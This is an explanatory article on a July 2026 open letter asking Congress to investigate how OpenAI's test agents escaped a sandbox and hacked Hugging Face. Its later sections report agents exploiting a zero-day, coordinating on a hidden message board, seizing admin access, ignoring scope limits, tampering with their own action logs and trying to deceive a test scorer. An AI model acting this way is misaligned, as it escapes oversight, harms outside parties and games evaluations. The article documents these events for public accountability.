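# The July 2026 open letter asking Congress to investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face hack

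## The breach as the public knew it when the letter appeared

Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asks Congress to investigate a computer break-in by AI agents. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, published the letter with dozens of other organizations and academics on July 31, ten days after OpenAI admitted its part. The signatories worked from press reports and a few posts by the two companies; OpenAI had not yet published a full account.

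OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Hugging Face, a startup based in New York, runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task with software tools by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The agents in this case ran on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from other systems. They got out by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about.

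### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task starts from a known security flaw, and the agent has to write a working attack that uses it. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that this is a different skill from finding flaws, and he considers it more dangerous. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Barbara campuses, the Max Planck Institute and Arizona State University published the test in May 2026. It has 898 tasks, all drawn from real flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped run it on their models.

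The tasks were hard for the models of that spring. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the most, 157 within a two-hour limit, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120. Those scores came with the target software's standard defenses switched off. With the defenses on, the models solved far fewer tasks, but still some. To guard against cheating, the designers blocked almost all internet access, allowing only what an agent needs to install software.

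OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, under a similar restriction, with some of its usual safeguards off. The models it sells are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block high-risk activity. For the test, OpenAI (2026) left out the classifiers and used models with reduced refusals, because it wanted to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". A model that refuses to attack anything gets a low score, which is a poor measure of the damage it could do if somebody got around its refusals. A company deciding how closely to guard a model needs the higher score that the model gets when it doesn't refuse.

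With this method, safety during the test depends entirely on containment and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged this when it listed better protections "during evaluation time" and better monitoring of internal tests among the lessons of the breach. In its August technical report, OpenAI later concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the breach as unsafe.

No federal statute governed the testing of frontier models in July 2026. The letter's signatories made this their central complaint, writing that companies were building and deploying such systems "without legally binding standards for safety, security, transparency, or accountability".

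### What the companies and the press disclosed

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach publicly, and it did not know who the attacker was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, the company said that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous agent system had driven it "end to end". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the breach had affected customer data. It had reported the matter to law enforcement.

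Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack from the more than 17,000 recorded events. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions, but not a test at a leading AI company. When staff tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. For the next few days, the press treated the case as a milestone in cybercrime by unknown attackers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, described it as apparently among the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack.

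On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It said a combination of its models had driven the breach, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, used a great deal of computation to get internet access, worked out that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. It called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary. The two companies were friendly in public, and the announcement included a statement from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration.

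OpenAI's announcement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) made that account look incomplete. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that an agent first tried to break out around July 9. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dated the intrusion at the company to July 11 to 13. Two of the unnamed sources said that OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of July 16, and that staff found traces of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. The companies first spoke about it on or around July 20, after Hugging Face had called the FBI.

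The "week" in later accounts therefore runs from the first escape attempt, around July 9, to some point after July 16. Counted from the end of the intrusion, the delay was several days. Most of the Reuters report relies on anonymous sources, though Wolf spoke on the record about the dates at Hugging Face and the first contact between the companies. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the main point in August, that it had not known for a week.

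Reuters also reported more troubling claims, on thinner evidence. Three people described earlier odd behavior, including notes an agent had left in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. One person said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was connected to the agent that attacked Hugging Face.

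That same day, July 24, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected complaints from industry experts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" about the breach and more openness across the industry about how companies use their own AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a rival startup, asked for a detailed transcript. Among other things, he wanted to know whether the lead agent had known about the hacking, or whether its aims had diverged from those of the agents it directed. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research posted thirteen points to explore, including whether the models had colluded. OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters at a press event the day before that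 the company was still investigating.

The fullest account available to the signatories again came from the victim. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructed about 17,600 actions over some four and a half days, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, Universal Time. The agent spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, which fits Wolf's dates, and the rest operating from a machine elsewhere on the internet. No human directed the individual steps. Most of the actions led nowhere, and a skilled person could have found the same weaknesses. In Hugging Face's view, the number of paths an agent could try and the speed with which it replaced the ones that failed were new.

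The two companies agreed on the motive, though Hugging Face was more careful, saying it believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test "as far as we were able to infer" from the logs. The damage fits that explanation. According to Hugging Face's report, the agent accessed customer content in only five datasets, and the only customer records it read were technical data about search queries. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's authors, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", since every destructive command it sent to the cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the result.

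Hugging Face later softened its description of the five datasets. On July 29, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted the report as saying that they held "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions". By August 3, when the security expert Schneier (2026) quoted the same passage in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had changed it to say only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to those challenges and solutions. The new wording leaves some doubt about whether the files contained the solutions, and so about whether the agent reached them.

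The July 27 report also showed that other parties' systems were involved. The agent had operated from a machine belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, which runs its customers' code on its own infrastructure. Modal objected to coverage that presented it as a second victim. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer had left its system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". Hugging Face amended its report on July 29 to make the same point. A source told Axios that the customer's system had ties to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. If so, the agent was still pursuing its assigned test after it escaped, according to Axios. Modal declined to comment on the connection.

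In an update on July 28, OpenAI said the breach had involved four outside accounts, each on a different service that it did not name. The agents used two of them to support their operation and only read data in the other two. OpenAI said it had also found a few more such cases in other tests, none comparable in severity or scale to the attack on Hugging Face. It described the unnamed model as an internal-only research prototype that was never intended for release and that it had since deactivated and encrypted. It also wrote that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part. That wording does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already out, so it does not support Forlini's reading that none of the models involved were intended for the public. The next day OpenAI named the security firm CrowdStrike as the outside reviewer of the actions taken on the networks, and Redwood Research and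 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the reviewers of the models' behavior.

Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week to meet officials and lawmakers, and had just said on a podcast that the breach had forced the company to pause model training. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies released a separate letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation after the news about Modal's customer, and the open letter followed within days.

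### What was still unknown on July 31

OpenAI had still not said when it discovered that its agents were responsible, or when the agents stopped. For the date of discovery, the public had only Reuters' anonymous sources. Hugging Face's reconstruction ends on July 13, by which point the company had repelled the intrusion, and OpenAI staff reportedly found the traces five or six days later. Public Citizen saw this interval as the most important gap. A member of its staff wrote in Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the public needed to know what had happened during it. On August 10, members of Congress were still asking OpenAI when it had fully stopped the agent, as the *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office shows.

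The list of models was incomplete too. OpenAI had named one and described another, and Brockman had told Fortune that these were two out of "a combination of different models". OpenAI had not explained which model did what or how they worked together. Casar asked for each model's name and version because press reports left it unclear whether the two were distinct models or versions of a single one.

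The least explained part of the breach was OpenAI's failure to notice it. Four people who described OpenAI's practices to Reuters came closest to giving a reason. They said the company often runs several tests at once, at high speed, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. That would explain a delay, but not whether anyone was supposed to be watching this test, or whether an alarm went off and nobody acted on it. Two members of the House asked OpenAI about the failure on the day the letter came out, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*.

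The public also did not know whether the FBI had opened an investigation, because the bureau declined to comment. OpenAI's technical report and the analysis by METR and Redwood Research appeared on August 26, nearly four weeks after the letter.

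## What the letter says, what it asks for and who signed it

The letter is headed *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident and Strengthen Federal AI Oversight*. The signatories connect their demands for an investigation and future law with an argument about who made the decisions that led to the breach.

### The argument

The signatories begin by complaining that Congress has been slow to pass a federal framework, although academics, civil society groups and even AI companies have called for better regulation for years. They then summarize the breach from press reports and say that OpenAI determined what the system could do, designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

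In this list, the signatories trace the breach to a company's decisions, which Congress can regulate. Much of the coverage in July instead described a "rogue" agent, which suggests that the machine was at fault. Public Citizen also used the word in its own press statements.

J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI governance, had made the same case more bluntly in Tech Policy Press a day earlier, calling the breach a "foreseeable governance failure rooted in private decision-making". Branch also wrote that OpenAI had "intentionally" not enabled the safeguards meant to contain the system. This confuses two kinds of safeguard, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the refusals and left out the classifiers but did use a sandbox to contain the agents. The letter avoids this confusion by saying, more mildly, that OpenAI "controlled the safeguards".

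The signatories also object that the law lets companies run "consequential real-world evaluations" with no enforceable standards for security, containment or independent oversight. Outsiders then bear the risk. Neither Hugging Face nor the Modal customer whose system the agent used had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The signatories want Congress to ensure that the public, "downstream organizations" and critical infrastructure do not carry most of the risk of frontier AI development. Economists argue similarly that a company that doesn't pay for the harm its pollution causes others will spend too little on preventing it.

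To show that the breach was not an anomaly, the signatories cite one earlier case, in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude models. They warn that "we may not be as fortunate next time".

The letter's argument ends with voluntary commitments, the safety promises that no law requires AI companies to make or keep. A group of technology companies had just announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a voluntary initiative on AI security. The signatories read the announcement as an admission that the risks are serious, but argue that such an alliance cannot set uniform standards, ensure independent evaluation, force companies to join or hold anyone accountable after a failure. The letter then asks Congress to view the alliance "not as further evidence" that relying only on voluntary commitments has reached its limit. The surrounding sentences make clear that the "not" is a mistake, which remains in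 Public Citizen's web version.

The argument that OpenAI was responsible is stronger than the argument for binding rules. OpenAI made the four choices, and the companies affected had no say in them. But a failure under voluntary rules does not prove that binding rules would have prevented it, and the signatories don't say which of the four choices a law should have constrained, or how. A law could require a more secure sandbox, constant monitoring or an outside evaluator, and each would have changed a different part of the test. The signatories conclude only that existing voluntary commitments are "not, by themselves, sufficient", which is more modest than their tone. Branch likewise conceded in the op-ed that the rules Public Citizen favors would not eliminate AI risk.

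### The requests

The signatories ask Congress to do four things:

- open an investigation into the breach immediately;
- examine whether the development and testing of frontier models require stronger safeguards in law and independent oversight;
- establish "risk-based guardrails", which usually means rules that are stricter for more dangerous systems;
- preserve the states' authority to respond to new AI risks and to adopt stronger protections.

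The second request leaves open whether new law is needed, but elsewhere in the letter the signatories tell Congress that it is. They write that the public deserves "safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill".

The fourth request, about the states, comes from an ongoing dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state law on the same subject. Common Dreams (2026) reported that in June 2026 Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups, including Public Citizen and Common Cause, asked congressional leaders of both parties to reject a bill that the groups said would stop states from regulating AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) quotes the groups' alternative: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." Without the fourth request, Congress could satisfy the third by passing a weak national standard that overrides stronger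 state laws.

The letter gives few practical details about the investigation. The signatories don't say which committee should run it or which witnesses to call, and they don't mention subpoenas. They set no deadline beyond "immediately", endorse no bill and list no questions for investigators to answer. MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026), a summary of Public Citizen's announcement, mentions oversight hearings, testimony from OpenAI executives and a factual record of events, none of which appear in the letter.

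The size of the coalition may explain the letter's vagueness, since dozens of groups can agree on an investigation more easily than on a bill. Public Citizen was far more specific in its own call for an investigation earlier that week, when it urged Congress to hold hearings at once and obtain all relevant incident reports and technical findings. Branch said that Sam Altman "should not be allowed to leave D.C." before Congress had sought public answers from him.

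The same statement, and Branch's op-ed after it, listed four safeguards for Congress to consider: mandatory incident reporting, independent safety evaluations, cybersecurity standards for frontier AI systems, and oversight of exceptionally capable models before deployment. The last might not have covered the breach, because OpenAI said it never intended to release the research model involved. The letter's vaguer language is an advantage here, since "development and testing" includes models that a company doesn't release.

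Public Citizen also wanted the government to have the power to intervene directly. Branch called for emergency powers so that officials would not have to rely on a company to decide whether to "pause, contain, or disable" a model that behaves dangerously. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, its response to the industry alliance, calls for regulators who can remove AI systems that pose risks. The coalition's letter does not ask for these powers.

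### The signatories

The published list of signatories has 43 organizations and 10 individuals, which fits the "more than 50" in MLex's summary. The layout garbles two names, apparently those of the Demand Progress Education Fund and Economic Security Project Action. A later web copy from Public Citizen has only nine individuals, omitting Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, without explanation.

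Climate and environmental groups form the largest bloc, with at least 14 of the 43 organizations. Some are large, such as Friends of the Earth and Stand.earth, and others are local, such as Mid-Ohio Valley Climate Action and the Long Beach Alliance for Clean Energy. The letter contains nothing about energy or pollution, but these groups probably became involved in AI issues because of data centers. Memphis Community Against Pollution, for example, has fought the gas turbines that power a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

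About seven signatories work mainly on AI or technology policy, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, EncodeAI, the Future of Life Institute and Public Knowledge. Public Citizen and Consumer Action represent consumers. Common Cause, Indivisible, Black Voters Matter Fund and Clean Elections Texas work on democracy and elections. The rest include United for Respect, which organizes retail workers, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network and a group called Animals Are Sentient Beings.

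Eight of the ten individual signers are professors, including three computer scientists, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Salil Vadhan and Jim Waldo of Harvard. The other five work in fields such as law, political science and communication. Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, a book about personalization on the internet, also signed. Neither Hugging Face nor any frontier AI company signed.

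Few of the organizations that signed specialize in computer security, so the list is better evidence of concern about AI among a wide range of advocacy groups than of agreement among experts about the breach.

FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes the organizations as "left-leaning" and "liberal-leaning", and also as the more neutral "public interest". FedScoop reasoned that Republicans, who controlled both the House and the Senate, might not be inclined to investigate on the advice of liberal groups, so the letter could instead preview what Democrats would pursue if they won a chamber in November.

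The label "progressive" is fair for much of the list. Progressives for Climate and the Center for Progressive Reform have the word in their names, and The Hill calls Public Citizen a "progressive consumer rights watchdog". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and others wrote to Democratic members of Congress in April 2026 to ask for AI rules "written by voters, not Trump cronies". Public Citizen and Common Cause also joined a 2025 campaign to keep xAI's chatbot Grok out of federal agencies. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups in that campaign objected to many of President Trump's policies.

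It fits the AI policy groups less well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* describes the organization as bipartisan. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 and say that individuals fund it, not industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican strategist. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has sought support from the left and the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, both signed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

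Some conservatives also distrust AI companies. Earlier in 2026 a group called Humans First urged Trump to test the most powerful models before their release. "We cannot trust these companies to police themselves", it wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. A group of the same name had signed the Tech Oversight Project's letter to Democrats. FedScoop's report also qualifies its prediction by describing lawmakers of both parties who cited the breach as a reason to legislate. "Left-leaning" therefore reasonably describes most of the coalition, but it doesn't reliably indicate who wanted an investigation.

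### The appeal to the White House

Some of the same people had written to Trump the day before. The July 30 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has 15 individual signers, most of whom lead or work for AI policy and research groups. Carson and Steinhauser led the effort, according to MacKenzie in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Branch signed for Public Citizen, and staff of the Future of Life Institute and Public Knowledge also signed, so at least five organizations supported both appeals. The other signers included Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI and Nate Soares, an author who has long warned about advanced AI.

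They asked the administration to open an investigation "with the support of independent auditors". Their request is more precise than the one to Congress. They wanted investigators to determine how the breach occurred, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They sent copies to the acting attorney general, the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, the White House science director and the national cyber director, who together could cover law enforcement, AI testing and cybersecurity.

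The two appeals also differ on what should follow. The July 30 letter called for the findings to support further executive action, building on an order Trump issued on June 2. That action would require transparency about companies' internal capabilities, tests and incidents, meaningful evaluation before deployment, and oversight of the release of models that pose serious risks. According to FedScoop, the June order called for voluntary commitments from AI developers, including letting the government review frontier models before deployment. The open letter treats such commitments as insufficient and links to the order without naming it.

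An executive order could start an investigation without a vote in Congress, but a later president could revoke the order. A statute would last longer and could create new legal duties and penalties. Groups that signed both letters could reasonably pursue both routes at once.

The July 30 signers were also gentler on OpenAI than Public Citizen and its allies, who wrote a day later that the attack "went unnoticed by OpenAI for a week". The July 30 signers wrote that the company had "diligently reported" the breach, although Hugging Face had disclosed it first and Reuters had already reported that OpenAI overlooked it for days. The two descriptions could both be true, since OpenAI could have been slow to notice the breach and candid about it afterward.

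The two letters also cite different evidence of earlier danger. The letter to Trump cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and a controlled test in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. The blackmail test resembles the breach more closely than the open letter's example of hackers using Claude does, because in both the test and the breach a model did something harmful that its developer had not intended.

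By November, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had supported both appeals, had also gone to court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that they and two other nonprofits were suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The lawsuit sought to stop the companies from developing advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, whereas the open letter had asked for guardrails.

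## How the letter's account compares with later findings

The signatories described the breach in one paragraph based on "public accounts". Much fuller evidence appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the technical report that the company released the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was one of the experts who had pressed OpenAI for details in July. OpenAI let them study the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

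Most of the signatories' claims proved accurate, though several understated what happened. They described one system that escaped once, but investigators found hundreds of agents working together, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs since May. The signatories were least accurate about what the agents were trying to achieve.

| The signatories' claim | What the August reports add | Result |
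|---|---|---|
| A system under test escaped through an unknown software flaw | Agents reached the internet this way on July 8; others had reached it in May | Held, but this was not the first escape |
| One "advanced OpenAI system" carried out the intrusion | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack, running on two models | Understated |
| The intrusion "went unnoticed by OpenAI for a week" | It lasted from July 11 to 13; OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 | Held, but leaves out earlier warnings |
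| The model was active outside its test environment for about four days | Agents were on the internet by July 8 and still loose in OpenAI's network on July 19 | Understated |
| It took thousands of actions "across the open internet" | Most of the roughly 17,600 known actions date from the days of the intrusion | Number held, location imprecise |
| It acted "to accomplish its assigned objective" | The instructions ruled out such shortcuts, and most agents wanted to fool the scoring | Imprecise |
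| The breach affected a Modal customer's account | Agents took over the customer's application and also used accounts elsewhere | Held, slightly understated |
| The breach was contained before it did more harm | Hugging Face shut the agents out, but many had already stopped for unknown reasons | Partly held |

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for about two months before the breach. In May and June the company was training several research models, including the internal-only one that later drove the attack. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12, according to OpenAI, an agent left a note on this service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.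 By May 26 agents had also found a way onto the internet.

On May 26, some of the agents created a repository on Hugging Face using credentials that its users had left exposed. OpenAI says this happened in unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion.

Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about them.

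On June 26 agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to the test and recognized that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice.

The agents continued until the volume of their activity crashed the service late on July 4. On July 5 responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known route to that control. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it paused some tests while it made repairs. A rebuilt service was running without the old messages by July 6, and tests of hacking ability resumed on July 7.

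OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But one team at the company had seen the board in late May, and the staff who answered the June 27 alert had identified it. Without this information, the leaders resumed testing after repairing one flaw in one service. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, and it is still reviewing how it handled them.

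The repairs soon failed, and agents reached a public website just after midnight Universal Time on July 8. Clearing the message board had not changed the internal-only research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when its agents could use the board and get online. The model's agents had set up a new board by the end of July 8.

The signatories knew almost nothing about this history. The only public hint was a Reuters report that an agent had apparently left notes for later versions of itself. The message board makes that report more credible, though OpenAI has not said whether the notes were on the board.

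The warnings strengthen the signatories' argument that OpenAI's decisions led to the breach. The signatories meant decisions about the design of the test and its safeguards, but OpenAI also let a test continue on June 27 after its agents had compromised an internal system, and resumed testing on July 7 after a worse compromise.

### How long the breach lasted and when OpenAI noticed

Once the agents were back on the internet, they took over an application belonging to a Modal customer on July 9. On July 10 they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed. They extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on July 11 and were running their own commands there by that afternoon. According to OpenAI, they went from one such foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut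 them out on July 13.

OpenAI's timeline shows no alert about any of this while it was happening. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected, not knowing that its own agents were behind the intrusion.

OpenAI's response began just after noon Universal Time on July 19, with an alert about suspicious activity inside its own network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that afternoon. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found traces of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

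"A week" is accurate if counted from July 13, when the intrusion ended, to July 20, when OpenAI recognized its agents' role. The intrusion had begun on July 11, nine days before OpenAI recognized that role. The July 19 alert came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet.

The signatories stated the delay as a fact when the evidence for it was still mostly Reuters' anonymous sources. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, a security vendor's article, more carefully called the delay "a reported finding" that the companies had not confirmed. OpenAI's own dates have since confirmed it. They also make the company's July 21 claim to have discovered the activity internally less flattering. The claim is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended and Hugging Face had announced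 it.

The signatories' figure of "approximately four days" comes from Hugging Face, whose reconstruction runs from July 9 to July 13. The first internet access that OpenAI recorded was about a day earlier, which extends the period to more than five and a half days. That longer period still ends when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Between July 13 and 19, the agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained full administrator access to a cluster of linked research computers. They were also outside their intended test environment during these attacks, so the signatories' figure covers less than half of the period from July 8 to 19.

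Their "thousands of autonomous actions" is a safe description of the roughly 17,600 that Hugging Face reconstructed. That total is probably an updated count of the "more than 17,000 recorded events" in the company's first disclosure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
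| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

About 28 percent of the actions came on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the rest took place during the two and a half days of the intrusion, so "across the open internet" describes only part of the activity. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) mistakenly reported that an agent had been in the company's systems for two and a half days before it carried out the 17,600 actions. That total includes what the agents did during those two and a half days.

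The total is also a minimum because Hugging Face counted only the actions it was "able to recover", according to a passage from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quoted by the forum user skybrian. The agents sent one another about four times that many messages and files.

### Hundreds of agents and two models

The signatories wrote about "an advanced OpenAI system" and "the model", as if a single AI agent had escaped and carried out the hack. Hugging Face's reports encouraged this reading because they also described one agent.

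Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and 13. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the test, each of which was supposed to work alone on its own task.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times on the board. Agents assigned work to one another and set rules for who could use shared tools. One agent that acted as an organizer sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When a way into Hugging Face appeared on July 11, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then established on the board joined in, and by the afternoon about 60 percent of the traffic concerned the attack.

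The agents cooperated, but they also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and in one case accidentally impersonated another agent. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test.

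A "system" can contain many agents, so the signatories' wording is technically true, but it omits the connection between agents that made the breach hard to contain. OpenAI had tried to isolate each agent, but all of them could reach the same package service, and a discovery by one could spread to hundreds within hours. A safety rule written for a single escaped model might not require a company to check whether its agents can communicate.

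The August reports also cleared up most of the confusion about the models involved. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the internal-only research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol. The company had trained it to persist at difficult work and collaborate with other agents, and only a small number of employees used it.

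Sol played a small part in the breach. One Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server using a method that another agent had shared. Other Sol agents read protected rows from one dataset and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The breach therefore can't be attributed entirely to an experimental model that the public would never have received.

A third model became involved only after the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents running on this internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. OpenAI says the model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next planned release, but had different final training.

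### What the agents were trying to do

The signatories wrote that the system broke into Hugging Face "to accomplish its assigned objective". The agents did start with an objective assigned by OpenAI, which was to complete ExploitGym tasks, and no human told them to attack another company.

The tasks did not call for such an attack, though. An agent was supposed to use the specified security flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success, and the instructions warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents understood that Hugging Face was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning, according to Wijk and colleagues. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. These concerns rarely changed what agents did. Only three to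 six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

The companies and the outside investigators differ on what the agents were looking for. In July both companies explained the attack as cheating, and OpenAI said the agents were trying to get test solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held its code or records of earlier tests. Agents also tampered with some of the records of their own actions for the same purpose. Most of this tampering was in small trials, which Wijk and colleagues found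 in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

To compare the two motives, the investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 expressed interest in solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks. The main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30 percent. These figures are rough because AI agents did the sorting and the investigators did not check it in detail. The investigators also warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

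The large overlap suggests that OpenAI's July explanation was more incomplete than wrong. In August OpenAI still called the search for solutions "a primary driver", but added that agents had often kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because they were worried about the scorer. That worry better explains those agents' attacks, since they no longer needed an answer. Hugging Face could not easily have discovered this from its own logs, which showed what the agents did but not the reasoning they wrote inside OpenAI's systems.

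The agents were also mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had obtained a flag. They could have submitted the flags they already had and passed. OpenAI said they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

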